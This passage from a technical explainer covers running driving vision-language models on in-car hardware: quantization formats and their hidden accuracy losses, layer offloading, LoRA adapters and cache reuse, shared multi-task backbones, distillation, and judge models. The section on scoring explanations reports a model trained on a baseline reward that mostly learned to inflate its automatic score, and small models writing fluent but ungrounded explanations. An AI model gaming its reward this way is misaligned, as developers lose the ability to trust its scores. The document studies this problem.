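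Decoding speed depends mainly on the number of bytes read, so INT4 and NVFP4 weights, which are nearly the same size, decode at similar speeds. In NVIDIA's benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B decoded 53.1 tokens a second in INT4 and 57.7 in NVFP4. But prefill of 376 tokens took 195.1 ms in INT4 and 25.7 ms in NVFP4. For Llama-3.1-8B, prefill took 215.5 ms in INT4 and 31.0 ms in NVFP4, a sevenfold difference.

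Part of the reason is that with INT4, the software has to expand each weight to 16 bits before multiplying, while with NVFP4, Thor multiplies 4-bit numbers directly, which its arithmetic units do much faster. This also explains why running eight requests at once raised INT4 throughput for the Llama model only from 50.8 to 135.3 tokens a second, a much smaller gain than with NVFP4.

Most of the sevenfold gap seems to come from slow INT4 code in that version of NVIDIA's software, rather than from the format itself. Processing 376 tokens with 7 billion weights takes about 5.3 trillion operations, so the INT4 version ran at 27 trillion operations a second. Waseem and Hassan measured 153 trillion a second for ordinary 16-bit multiplication on a Jetson Thor, fast enough to do the same work in about 34 ms. They also found INT4 faster than NVFP4 when they used other software libraries and a 605-token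 prompt. INT4 prefill was 1.62 times as fast as BF16, compared with 1.49 times for NVFP4, and INT4 decoding was 3.33 times as fast as BF16, compared with 2.60 times for NVFP4.

Using fewer bits can make a model slower. *LoopQ* (Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin, 2026) compared quantized robot vision-language-action models with their 16-bit originals on the same software. Quantization cut memory use by a factor of two to three, but every 4-bit version tested on Jetson Thor was slower, by up to 1.9 times. One of the models, π0.5, processes its whole prompt in a single pass, so smaller backbone weights save little time. Its action head, whose speed depends on memory bandwidth, stayed in 16 bits. An engineer choosing a format has to time the model with the car's own software and prompt length.

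### What low precision costs

A quantized driving model can look accurate on average and still be worse in dangerous situations. According to *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), safety-critical interactions make up less than 0.03% of driving time, or about one second an hour. A model could fail in all of them without noticeably changing its average accuracy over ordinary driving.

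Robot-arm tests show that a standard benchmark can easily miss such losses. Bukhari and colleagues ran quantized models on a standard set of simulated tasks and on versions with altered cameras, lighting, backgrounds or object positions. Some models that showed no significant loss on the standard tasks lost 1.5 to 4.3 percentage points on the altered ones. Most of these losses occurred with two quantization methods designed for VLAs. Plain rounding did as well as established methods such as AWQ.

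*Quantizing in the Loop* (2026) offers an explanation, which it calls quantization drift. Quantization software chooses its rounding to suit a set of sample inputs, so the remaining errors are ones those samples don't reveal. A robot running the quantized model then acts slightly differently, reaches a situation unlike the samples, and makes a larger error there. A car whose samples came mostly from ordinary driving could have the same problem in a rare scene. The paper's evidence is for 2-bit models, where the best existing methods lost between 4 and 62 points in altered scenes, so drift at 4 bits may be much milder.

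Low-precision activations are riskier than low-precision weights. In *VLAQuantBench* (2026), π0.5 succeeded in 94 to 99% of runs on each group of tasks with 4-bit weights, about the same as at full precision. With 4-bit activations as well, it failed every run. Another model, OpenVLA-OFT, did well with 8-bit weights, but its success rate fell to between 2.5% and 64% with 8-bit activations. These runs used plain rounding, so the results may not hold for NVFP4 as carmakers would use it. *BitTP* (2026) found a related failure in a language model that forecasts paths. With quantized activations, the model sometimes wrote very long strings of tokens that never formed a valid path, which in a car would also break the deadline.

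More training can recover some of the lost accuracy. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025) reports that accuracy fell slightly when NVIDIA converted one of its VLMs to NVFP4, and that the developers then trained the quantized model to match the original's outputs. *Beyond Output Matching* (2026) reports that direct conversion often does more harm to compact models, which cars need, and to models tuned by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

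Developers can also leave the sensitive parts of a model unquantized. *ASENA* (2026) ran a robot-navigation model in FP8 on a Jetson Thor but kept its vision encoder in BF16. Memory fell from 8.28 to 5.63 GiB, and the model ran 2.67 times as fast. It predicted the same full path as the BF16 version on 83% of test inputs, and quantizing the vision encoder as well lowered the agreement. A different path isn't necessarily worse, so agreement rates don't show whether a model still drives safely.

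*A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) is the closest test to driving. The researchers put a small control network through five courses in a driving simulator, and its 8-bit version passed all five. They then removed 92% of the network's weights and retrained it, and it again passed all five at 32 and 16 bits. But when they converted this smaller network to 8 bits, it stopped correctly at a stop line and then never moved again in five of eight runs. A second 8-bit version, trained to allow for rounding, drove through the line in four of eight runs.

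The version that ran the stop line would have scored better than the one that froze if they had been scored on how closely their actions matched the original network's. Bukhari and colleagues likewise found that errors on recorded frames varied about twentyfold between methods, with no difference in task success. Irfan and colleagues' smaller network had only 6,210 weights, so little can be inferred from their results about how often a VLA with billions of weights would fail in this way. The results do show that an assessor needs to see the quantized model drive, including in scenes where it must stop and start again.

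### Running a model that does not fit

Moving part of a model out of GPU memory preserves its full precision. Hu and colleagues did this with Orion, which needs about 45 GB, by splitting it between a GPU and a CPU. Their test vehicle's GPU had 48 GB, but Autoware was already using 7.8 GB, so Orion did not fit in the remaining memory. They kept the vision encoder and the first 16 of the backbone's 32 layers on the GPU and moved the other 16 to the CPU, which had its own memory. Orion then used 29 GB of GPU memory and 22 GB of CPU memory, and it ran alongside Autoware.

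The 530 ms they report for the vehicle is the interval between plans, not the latency or the plan age, since it matches their output rate of 1.89 plans a second. In their bench test, the split raised the average plan age from 0.78 to 0.96 s, even though plans came more often. If latency rose from the bench to the vehicle in the same proportion as the interval, it was about 1 s on the vehicle, and the average plan age was nearly 1.3 s.

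This method would not help on most in-vehicle computers, where the CPU and GPU share one memory. Moving layers from one to the other frees no space, and in the bench test total memory use rose slightly, from about 50 to 51 GB. The split also needs a powerful CPU. Hu and colleagues used an Intel server processor with special instructions for matrix arithmetic. Running the backbone on the CPU took 11 s before they optimised the software for this processor and 0.7 s afterwards. Orion also slowed sharply when fewer than about 30% of the processor's 102 threads were available.

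The alternative is to leave all the calculation on the GPU and bring in the weights as it needs them. Roh and colleagues ran Alpamayo 1 this way on a desktop card with 16 GB. A standard tool for the job took 14.52 s per run. They improved on it in three steps:

- Loading one whole layer at a time cut the time to 12.72 s and GPU memory to 4 GB.
- Copying the next layer while the GPU worked on the current one cut the time to 10.93 s.
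- Keeping 28 of the backbone's 36 layers permanently on the GPU cut it to 4.09 s, using 14.4 GB.

The same card would need an estimated 2.86 s if it had enough memory for the whole model. The output matched the unmodified model's exactly.

Copying layers to the GPU ahead of time works well in prefill but not in decoding. Each backbone layer took 10.9 ms to copy. In prefill, the GPU spent 16.6 ms computing each layer, so the next one arrived in time. In decoding, it spent only 0.9 ms on each layer and then waited about 10 ms for the next. Copying all 36 layers took 0.39 s per token, or more than 8 s for the 21 tokens in the test, which is why keeping layers on the GPU gave the biggest improvement.

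On a shared-memory chip, swapping weights from CPU memory has the same drawback as the Orion split, because the weights still occupy the memory that is short of space. The software would have to fetch them from storage instead. *EdgeVLN* tested this on the Jetson Orin NX, which has shared memory. The BF16 model didn't fit, so 20 of its 28 layers stayed in memory and the rest were read from storage for every token. Each step took 13.98 s. A 4-bit version that fitted entirely in memory took 0.67 s per step and reached its destination almost as often, in 57.3% of simulated runs compared with 57.7% for the BF16 model.

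## Serving several tasks from one shared model

Sharing one model between tasks saves memory and can raise throughput compared with running a separate full model for each. Engineers can do it in three ways:

- **Task heads.** One backbone processes the images, and a separate output network for each task turns the backbone's features into boxes, lanes, a path or a score.
- **Adapters.** The backbone stays fixed, and each task adds its own small set of weights to it.
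- **Prompts.** Every task uses exactly the same weights, and only the question changes.

This table compares the options for five tasks that all use the road cameras, with a 7-billion-weight model in NVFP4:

| Arrangement | Weights in memory | Prefills of the road images | Tasks that a change to one task can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five full models | 20 GB | Five | Only that one |
| One backbone, five heads | 4 GB plus the heads | One | All, if the backbone changes |
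| One backbone, five adapters | 5 GB | Usually five | Only that one |
| One model, five prompts | 4 GB | One, if the software can reuse it | All, if the weights change |

Heads are not always small. Alpamayo 1's action head takes 4.56 GB in 16-bit form, more than the whole 4-bit backbone in this example.

### The size of an adapter

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the usual kind of adapter, leaves each matrix of weights W unchanged and adds a correction made from two much thinner matrices, A and B:

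output = W·x + B·(A·x)

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has 16.8 million weights. At a rank of 32, A has 32 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 32 columns. Together they have 2 × 32 × 4,096 = 262,144 weights, about 1.6% as many as W. But A reduces the input to 32 numbers, so the correction can change the output in only 32 independent directions.

If an adapter adds 1.6% more weights throughout a 7-billion-weight model, it has about 110 million weights. In 16-bit form, one adapter takes 0.22 GB and five take 1.1 GB. Each adapter adds nearly 6% to the memory used by a 4-bit backbone. The chip also has to read the adapter for every token, which lowers the maximum decoding speed by about 5%.

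NVIDIA's *LoRA (Low-Rank Adaptation)*, a guide to adapters in its vehicle software, describes a setup in which each request names the adapter it needs, so the car can switch tasks without reloading the backbone. Engineers set the maximum adapter rank when they build the model for the chip. They can also merge an adapter into the backbone permanently, which removes the extra reading a separate adapter requires but produces a separate full model for that task.

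The software requires all requests in a batch to use the same adapter. A planner and a cabin assistant with different adapters therefore can't decode in the same batch, so they lose the throughput gain from shared weights. The software also needs a separate recording of its GPU operations for each adapter, which takes extra memory, according to NVIDIA's *Advanced Runtime Features*.

### Why adapters usually repeat prefill

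The backbone multiplies each token's features by two weight matrices to compute the keys and values in the KV cache. If an adapter changes either matrix, the cache it produces differs from every other task's cache. An adapter that changes neither matrix still changes the layer's output, which is the next layer's input, so the keys and values differ from that next layer on.

Serving software therefore keeps a separate cache for each adapter. NVIDIA's *System Prompt Cache* describes a feature of the vehicle software that stores the KV cache for a repeated instruction and indexes each entry by both the text and the adapter's name. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) explains that vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, also keeps adapters' caches separate by default.

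Adapters save memory on weights, but each task has to repeat prefill. At the NVFP4 prefill speed in NVIDIA's benchmark of a 7-billion-weight VLM, prefilling the 2,560 image tokens from Alpamayo 1.5's cameras would take about 175 ms for one task and 0.87 s for five tasks, each with its own adapter. A car at 30 m/s travels 21 m in the extra 0.7 s. The tasks can still share the image encoding if the adapters don't change the vision encoder, as in vLLM, where adapters apply only to the language backbone of a multimodal model.

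Researchers have proposed several ways to avoid the repeated prefill:

- **Switch the adapter on late.** With Activated LoRA, the backbone processes the shared input with its original weights, and the adapter takes effect only when the task begins. All tasks can then use the same cache exactly. The adapter can't change how the backbone processes the images, only what it does with the result.
- **Store only the difference.** *LRAgent* (2026) keeps one cache for all adapters and stores each adapter's contribution in compressed form. At rank 32, that is 32 numbers per token and layer, against 1,024 for a full value in Alpamayo 1's backbone. The method is approximate because it ignores small differences in the inputs to each layer.
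- **Reuse the cache anyway.** *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters* (2026) examines how much of an ordinary adapter's behaviour survives when it uses a cache from a shared prefill. Correcting the cache with a fitted linear formula did not help.

These methods come from general language-model serving. A carmaker would have to check that they preserve driving quality, particularly the two approximate ones.

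Tasks that differ only in their prompts avoid the problem. vLLM reuses a block of cached tokens only if everything before it is also identical, so the tasks can share cached image tokens only if the images come before each task's question. NVIDIA's instruction cache accepts only text, so it can't store the images.

### Adapters for judging speed

In *Speed in the Blind Spot*, Winter, Englmeier and Flohr (2026) trained rank-32 adapters for three tasks: judging another vehicle's speed, the car's own speed, and the speed the car should have three seconds later. They used two models, the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B and Alpamayo 1.5. Each model received five front-camera frames covering two seconds and chose between "stopped", "slow" and "moderate". The scores below give each class equal weight, and random guessing would score 33.

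| Task | Qwen3-VL before | Qwen3-VL after | Alpamayo 1.5 before | Alpamayo 1.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle's speed | 30.5 | 71.0 | 29.7 | 52.9 |
| Own speed | 40.9 | 90.1 | 44.3 | 79.4 |
| Own speed in 3 s | 51.4 | 72.4 | 32.9 | 50.6 |

Estimating the car's own speed is a useful test of whether a model can perceive motion, although a car doesn't need a VLM for this because it measures its speed at the wheels. A simple classifier reading Qwen3-VL's internal features scored 77.3 on the task before any adapter training. Much of the information was therefore already in those features, and the adapter mainly trained the model to output it.

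The scores overstate the other two results. Training Qwen3-VL to give speeds in km/h cut its average error for another vehicle's speed from 15.5 to 8.8 km/h, but always answering with the median speed gives an error of only 11.7 km/h. For the car's own speed three seconds ahead, the error fell from 10.6 to 6.7 km/h, which is still worse than the 4.1 km/h error from assuming that the car keeps its present speed. Shuffling the earlier frames barely changed the adapted model's score on this task, from 72.4 to 72.2, so the adapter had mostly learned something other than motion.

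An adapter can also do poorly on tasks close to the one it was trained on. Qwen3-VL adapters trained on the three speed classes did badly when the answer had to be in km/h. Their error for the car's own speed was 15.5 km/h, compared with 10.4 km/h without an adapter. Training on km/h carried over to the classes much better.

Several tasks could share one vision encoder, run once per frame, if each task's adapter changed only the language part of the model. In tests on the car's own speed, adapting only the language part of Qwen3-VL scored 89.0, almost as high as adapting the whole model. For Alpamayo 1.5, it scored 82.4, higher than adapting the whole model. The tests used Alpamayo's text output and left out its action head, so they don't show whether its planned paths have the same weaknesses.

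### One model with four kinds of question

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DriveRX*, trained one 8-billion-weight model to answer questions about perception, prediction, planning and the car's behaviour. It answers each question from the images alone, without seeing its answers to the others. The training was reinforcement learning, with a different scoring guide for each kind of question. They compared one jointly trained model with four models trained separately at the same data scale:

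| Training | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 31.4 | 41.5 | 51.2 | 50.5 |
| Separate | 24.7 | 46.6 | 76.1 | 55.2 |
| Joint | 32.9 | 52.2 | 78.6 | 62.0 |

The joint model did best on all four tasks. It led separate training by eight points on perception, mostly because separate training made perception worse than in the base model. GPT-3.5-Turbo did the scoring, and its scores correlated only moderately (0.66) with human scores in a check of 300 samples.

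The model is far from meeting a planning deadline. It took 1.06 s to answer a perception question, generating 363 tokens on average, so four such questions in a row would take more than four seconds. Diao and colleagues did not test it in real time or use it for driving.

### Which layers driving tasks can share

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, in which tokens gather information from one another, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token separately. *OneDrive* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether both parts are useful for a task other than writing text. The researchers took the first six layers of two VLMs and trained them to detect objects in 3D, starting each part from either its pretrained weights or random ones. The scores are on the nuScenes detection scale, where higher is better.

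| Attention | Feed-forward | InternVL3-1B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Pretrained | 31.95 | 27.14 |
| Pretrained | Random | 32.05 | 31.37 |
| Random | Pretrained | 29.90 | 27.95 |
| Random | Random | 31.48 | 30.15 |

Pretrained attention with new feed-forward layers did best in both models, but it beat starting from scratch by only 0.6 and 1.2 points. Reusing feed-forward layers did clearer harm, especially in the Qwen model, where it lowered the score by 4.2 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers trained for text are too specialised, while attention learns general ways of matching a query to parts of an image. The test covered only detection, with the vision encoder frozen.

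The full model, OneDrive, builds on this result. Image tokens, text and query tokens for objects, lanes and the planned path all pass through the same attention layers. Detection, lanes and planning each have their own feed-forward layers, while text uses the original ones. The early layers produce the path, so the car can skip the later layers when it needs no text. Run this way, OneDrive took 156 ms per frame on the NAVSIM driving benchmark, against 263 ms for a comparable model, ReCogDrive. With all the cameras of the nuScenes dataset, it took 513 ms. OneDrive's timings come from an H20, a data-centre GPU.

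OneDrive also planned better when it was trained on several tasks together. A version trained only to plan had an average path error of 0.32 m and collided with recorded road users in 0.42% of cases. For a version trained on perception and then on all tasks jointly, the figures were 0.28 m and 0.18%. Sharing doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the joint stage also added training time and unfroze the vision encoder. In a separate detection test, unfreezing the encoder raised the score from 33.9 to 47.7.

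### Xiaomi-Drive-o1: five tasks on one backbone

The most complete published example of task sharing is Xiaomi-Drive-o1, which Xiaomi's car division presented in *DriveFoundry* (2026) in November. It has versions with 0.8 and 9 billion weights, both built on the Qwen3.5 VLM. Each of its five tasks has its own query tokens, adapter and output head:

| Task | What it produces |
|---|---|
| Perception | Objects, road geometry, image regions and depth |
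| Causation | The factors that matter now, and the decisions they affect |
| Action | Driving decisions and candidate paths covering 6.4 s |
| World | A prediction of what the cameras would see 1, 2 and 3 s into a candidate path |
| Value | Ratings of each candidate for safety, comfort, efficiency, rule compliance and navigation |

The tasks pass internal features to one another instead of text, so the model doesn't have to write out an explanation token by token between tasks. For example, Causation receives features from Perception, and Value receives features from World for the path it is rating. The model can also skip tasks. The fast mode runs only Action and Value. A slower mode runs Perception and Causation first, and the full mode also runs World before Value.

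To measure what each task contributes, Xiaomi's researchers added them one at a time to a version with Action alone. They scored the chosen path on 2,574 difficult recorded examples:

| Tasks running | Path error over 5 s | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 1.93 m | 17.05% |
| + Perception | 1.61 m | 16.38% |
| + Causation | 1.57 m | 16.07% |
| + Value | 1.46 m | 13.17% |
| + World | 1.47 m | 11.40% |

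Perception improved accuracy the most, while Value and World did the most to prevent collisions. World reduced collisions without bringing the path any closer to the recorded one, so its benefit would not show up in path error alone.

Causation has a small effect here but a large one in confusing scenes. The researchers built two sets of 200 clips in which similar-looking scenes call for different actions, such as roadworks that block the lane and roadworks beside it. Adding Causation raised the share of clips handled correctly from 60.5% to 84.5% for roadworks, and from 45.5% to 73.5% for stationary vehicles.

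### The gain from joint training

In the ablation, each added task also added computation, but a second experiment with the 0.8-billion-weight model held computation fixed. The researchers compared a baseline with a jointly trained model, both running on the fast path with the same number of tokens. The jointly trained model had learned the Perception, Causation and World tasks but did not run them. Its minADE over five seconds was 0.89 m, 54% lower than the baseline's 1.93 m.

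This can happen because all the tasks adjust the same backbone weights. Let R be the planning error and L the error on another task. A small training step of size η that reduces L changes R by approximately:

change in R ≈ −η · (gradient of R) · (gradient of L)

Learning the other task also improves planning if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, which makes their dot product positive, but it makes planning worse if they point in opposite directions.

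The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper labels the baseline's errors in two different ways. In this experiment, the errors of 0.66 m over three seconds and 1.93 m over five are labeled minADE, the error of the best of six paths. In the ablation, the same numbers are labeled as the error of the one path the model chose. Both labels can be right only if the baseline's six paths were almost identical. Otherwise, the 54% improvement may come from comparing two different measures.

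Joint training also did better in the AlpaSim driving simulator, where this problem doesn't arise. Close encounters with other road users fell from 43.6% to 30.8% of runs, and runs in which the car left the road fell from 23.9% to 19.7%.

Xiaomi's researchers also compared their models with NVIDIA's in 1,607 AlpaSim scenarios:

| Model | Weights | Close encounters | Left the road | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
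| Xiaomi-Drive-o1 | 0.8 billion | 23.7% | 12.7% | 58.0% |
| Xiaomi-Drive-o1 | 9 billion | 19.1% | 9.8% | 62.6% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 9.8 billion | 20.7% | 19.9% | 59.0% |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 34 billion | 21.9% | 10.3% | 64.3% |

The larger Xiaomi model had the lowest rates of close encounters and road departures, but Alpamayo 2 Super got further along its routes.

### A scheduler that decides which tasks to run

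Xiaomi-Drive-o1 starts every decision on the fast path. Action proposes paths, Value rates them, and a separate set of rules removes any that are not feasible. If the best remaining path is good enough, the model stops there. Otherwise, a small network called the value-of-computation head estimates whether more work would help. The options are to run Perception, Causation or World, or to give one of them more tokens. For each option, the head estimates:

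net benefit = (quality of the path chosen after the extra work) − (quality of the path chosen now) − λ × (extra computation)

The constant λ sets the penalty for computation. Suppose, for illustration, that the current path scores 0.70 and the extra work carries a penalty of 0.05. If the head predicts a path scoring 0.78, the net benefit is 0.03 and the work is worthwhile. If it predicts 0.73, the net benefit is −0.02 and the model should stop.

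To train the head, the researchers saved the model's state partway through a decision, ran different options from that point, and compared the resulting paths. In the car, the scheduler reserves some time for the controller and considers only options that fit into the remaining time and memory. If time runs out without an acceptable path, the car uses a fallback.

| 0.8-billion-weight model, jointly trained | Tokens used | minADE over 5 s | Close encounters | Left the road |
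|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast path only | 13% | 0.89 m | 30.8% | 19.7% |
| Scheduler | 28% | 0.80 m | 23.7% | 12.7% |
| Full path every time | 100% | 0.83 m | 23.5% | 12.5% |

In the simulator, the scheduler nearly matched full reasoning while using an average of 28% of the tokens. If every decision used either 13% or 100% of the tokens, that average would mean about one in six took the full path, probably in difficult scenes. The scheduler leaves more GPU time for other software on ordinary roads, but the computer must still be fast enough to meet the planner's deadline on any path the scheduler may select in a hard scene.

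In road tests, Xiaomi-Drive-o1 ran at 10 Hz on an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card with nearly four times DRIVE Thor's memory bandwidth, so the result doesn't establish that it can run that fast on a car's own computer. The output rate also doesn't show how long each plan took to produce.

### The case against sharing

Tasks that share weights can degrade one another. In OneDrive's joint training, Zhang and colleagues varied the weight given to planning errors. Doubling it from the best setting lowered the detection score from 45.75 to 44.72 without improving planning. Path error rose slightly, from 0.280 to 0.286 m, and the collision rate rose from 0.18% to 0.29%.

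Developers can limit this by continuing to train the old tasks while they improve a new one. Xiaomi's researchers do so when they tune Action by reinforcement learning, and Zhang and colleagues found that continued text training slightly improved detection and reduced collisions. Separate feed-forward layers give each task some weights of its own. Adapters separate the tasks further, because training one adapter doesn't change the backbone or the other adapters. But then training on one task can't improve the others, as it did in DriveRX and Xiaomi-Drive-o1. Xiaomi's researchers say they have not yet measured how well the model retains the other tasks over repeated rounds of training.

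Sharing a model also means more testing after each update. If engineers retrain a shared backbone to handle roadworks better, they may also change how the car describes hazards or rates its own plans, so they have to retest every task. In Xiaomi's system, they also have to recheck the scheduler, because it learned the value of extra work from an earlier version of the model. If each task has its own adapter, engineers can replace the planning adapter without changing any weights the cabin assistant uses. They still have to repeat the timing tests because the tasks share a GPU, and they have to retest every adapter if they update the backbone.

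The most serious objection to sharing a backbone is that a single error may also undermine the safety checks. If the backbone fails to detect a pedestrian, Action may plan a path through the pedestrian, World may predict an empty road, and Value may rate the path as safe. *DriveFoundry* acknowledges that sharing may correlate the errors of World and Value.

Winter and colleagues found a related failure when they gave six unadapted models a false value for the car's speed that the video contradicted. The models' answers mostly followed the false value. Their median score fell to 11 for current speed and 19 for speed three seconds later, both well below random guessing. If a planner and a checker run on such a model and receive the same false speed, both are likely to make errors.

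Suppose one plan in 1,000 is dangerous, and a check misses one dangerous plan in 100. If the check's errors are independent of the planner's, one plan in 100,000 will be dangerous and still pass. If half of the dangerous plans come from a mistake that the check shares, that rises to about one in 2,000, or 50 times as many.

A check that shares the model's backbone can still reduce collisions. Adding Value, which uses the same backbone as Action, cut Xiaomi-Drive-o1's collision rate from 16.07% to 13.17%. Xiaomi's rule-based check is somewhat more independent, but it can't catch a collision with a pedestrian who is missing from its input. A car therefore also needs a safety channel that does not depend on the shared model.

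A dedicated object detector could supply that channel, and accuracy alone may justify keeping one. Zhang and colleagues found that detection was noticeably worse with a VLM's vision encoder than with a standard one, partly because VLMs shrink the image features before the backbone receives them. Driver monitoring gains less from sharing because it uses a cabin-facing camera and can't reuse the prefill of the road images. Planning, describing hazards and explaining the car's actions are better candidates because they all need the same view of the road at the same moment.

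## Choosing the model's size and when it reasons

How long an on-board model takes to run depends mostly on how many weights it has and how often it writes out its reasoning. The chip reads the whole backbone from memory to generate each token, so reasoning time is proportional to the size of the backbone multiplied by the number of tokens.

### What a larger model costs and gains

NVIDIA's driving models now span a wide range of sizes. The largest, which NVIDIA's *Alpamayo2 Super* (2026) describes, has a 32-billion-weight backbone and a 2-billion-weight action head. The smallest, Alpamayo 2 Edge, came out on 10 November 2026 and has a backbone of 2.45 billion weights. These are the shortest possible decoding times on DRIVE Thor at one byte per weight, for 16 tokens of reasoning, the average for Alpamayo 1.5:

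| Model | Backbone | Time per token | 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 32 billion | 117 ms | 1.9 s |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8 billion | 29 ms | 0.47 s |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge | 2.45 billion | 9 ms | 0.14 s |

Only the smallest model could generate this much text, one token at a time, within the 340 ms planning deadline calculated earlier for motorway speed. Alpamayo 2 Super's weights also take up 68 GB in 16-bit form, which is more than DRIVE Thor's total memory.

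The benefit of the extra weights is less clear. In Xiaomi's simulator comparison, a model with 0.8 billion weights left the road less often than Alpamayo 1.5, though it had slightly more close encounters. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a network of 68 million weights, less than 1% of Alpamayo 1.5's size, that scored higher than both Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in the AlpaSim simulator. The network takes two images from a single front camera, one current and one from a second earlier, along with the car's speed and optional points along the route. Training took under a day on eight data-centre GPUs. The training data included about seven hours of AlpaSim's own training scenes, which may have helped its score.

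Careful training explains much of that result. Recorded driving is mostly steady, so a network can predict future speed quite well by repeating the current speed. A network that does this brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. KE:SAI's developers trained perception first, without the car's speed, and added speed and route points in later stages. A larger network trained on the same recordings could also learn to repeat the current speed.

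A network this small can't explain a manoeuvre, answer a passenger or use general knowledge about an object it has never encountered on the road. The reasons to use billions of weights are therefore rare scenes and the other tasks that share the model. On ordinary roads, a carmaker that only needs a path may do as well with a much smaller network.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a small student model to imitate a large teacher. Only the student runs in the car, so the teacher can run in a data centre without having to meet the car's real-time limits. Hugging Face's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* names output supervision and feature supervision as two ways to train a student from Alpamayo 2 Super.

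With output supervision, the teacher processes recorded drives and generates explanations and paths, and the student learns to reproduce them. The student can also learn from the teacher's probabilities. For example, the teacher might give "yield" a probability of 0.60, "slow down" 0.35 and "continue" 0.05. A plain label would contain only "yield", while the probabilities also show the student that slowing down is nearly as good and continuing is a serious mistake.

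With feature supervision, training reduces the difference between the two models' internal features at chosen layers. The student's layers are usually narrower, so developers add a small matrix that converts its features to the teacher's width and remove it after training. In both methods, developers usually keep the recorded human drive as a second target:

training error = error against the recording + α × error against the teacher

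A larger α makes the student follow the teacher more closely, including where the teacher is wrong.

According to *英伟达博客发声*, an article on the Chinese technology news site Leiphone, NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 2 Edge on explanations generated by Alpamayo 2 Super. The dataset contains about 115,000 hours of video and 3.7 million explanations. The labelling software first finds the moments when the recorded car changed its behaviour, for example by starting to brake. Labelling every frame would have filled the dataset with near-identical descriptions of steady driving. Alpamayo 2 Super then generates an explanation for each change, and a further check tests whether the images support it and whether it matches what the car did. Leiphone notes that the explanations may still reflect Alpamayo 2 Super's biases.

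### Alpamayo 2 Edge

NVIDIA designed this model, unlike the earlier Alpamayo models, to run in the car on DRIVE Thor. At each step, the model takes 22 images from six cameras. The wide and telephoto front cameras supply five each, going back two seconds, and the four side and rear cameras supply three each, going back one second. The model also receives the car's own motion over the past 1.9 seconds. The path it outputs has the same length and form as Alpamayo 1's.

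The action head has shrunk even more than the backbone, from about 2.3 billion weights in Alpamayo 1 to 0.2 billion. At two bytes per weight, reading the head's weights takes at least 1.5 ms per pass, or 15 ms for the ten passes in the standard settings. Alpamayo 1's head takes at least 84 ms for five passes. Training uses errors in the path to adjust the action head but not the backbone, which protects the backbone's language and vision skills. But if the backbone fails to detect a cyclist, training the head on better paths can't fix that.

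The model writes a causal explanation only in some scenes. In routine driving, it outputs one special token that marks the scene as normal, then generates the path. The vision encoder and the action head run in both cases. At 9 ms per token, replacing 16 tokens with one saves about 135 ms of ordinary decoding.

After distillation, NVIDIA trained the model further by closed-loop reinforcement learning in its AlpaGym software. A student model trained only on recordings never sees the results of its own mistakes, because the next frame always shows where the human driver went. In AlpaGym, the simulated car follows the model's path, the next images show the result, and the reward depends on how the whole drive goes. NVIDIA reports that this training improved closed-loop driving performance by 48.9% over the best version without it. Leiphone reports that over 875 AlpaSim scenarios, each run three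 times, the model drove an average of 15.15 km between events in which it caused a collision or left the road. This figure is useful for comparing models on the same scenarios but doesn't predict an accident rate on real roads. In a separate open-loop test on 1,392 samples, the model's minADE over five seconds was 0.52 m.

According to the AI-generated summary above NVIDIA's post, the latency on DRIVE AGX Thor is 160 to 190 ms from camera pixels to finished path. A single run therefore meets the 340 ms limit with at least 150 ms to spare. When the model runs back to back, its worst-case response time is 380 ms, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 11.4 m.

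The summary gives the range but not a percentile, the length of the reasoning or the other load on the chip. NVIDIA's deployment recipe stores weights in FP8, so generating 16 tokens one at a time would take 144 ms, leaving at most 46 ms for encoding 22 images, prefill and the action head. The recipe also uses speculative decoding, which can produce several tokens per pass over the weights. An assessor would still want separate timings for frames with and without an explanation, measured while the car's other software is running.

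### Scoring the explanations

A small model can learn to write fluent explanations that have little to do with the scene. NVIDIA's AlpaJudge model scores explanations so that developers can detect this and train against it. One version compares an explanation with a reference text, without the images. The other receives the explanation, the front camera images, and the car's past and future manoeuvres. It gives 60% of the score for choosing the right action and for safety, and 40% for whether the explanation fits the images, covers what matters and gets the causes right. This version can only work offline because it needs the car's future manoeuvres as input.

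Developers use the scores to choose training examples. They select explanations with middling scores, which leave room for improvement, and this raised the share of such explanations in the data from 27% to 81%. The scores also serve as rewards, so a poor judge harms training. Leiphone reports that in a test on Alpamayo 2 Super, training with a baseline reward raised the automatic score by 13.4% but human ratings by only 1.8%, because the model had mostly learned to raise its score. With AlpaJudge as the reward, the automatic score rose by 10.2% and human ratings by 11.4%.

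Better explanations don't guarantee better driving, either. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *VeriFine*, another NVIDIA project, trained a driving model with several judges and measured its explanations and its paths:

| Judge used for training | Explanation score | minADE |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 60.6 | 1.049 m |
| LingoJudge, an older text-only judge | 65.8 | 1.172 m |
| VeriFine, first version | 67.3 | 1.106 m |
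| VeriFine, third version | 71.6 | 1.029 m |

Training with LingoJudge improved the explanations but made the paths 12% worse. Even the best judge, which the researchers had refined twice with human help, raised the explanation score by 18% but reduced the path error by only 2%. Developers who use such rewards need to track path error separately. NVIDIA's training also rewards path accuracy and comfort.

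### TuringPAI on an older chip

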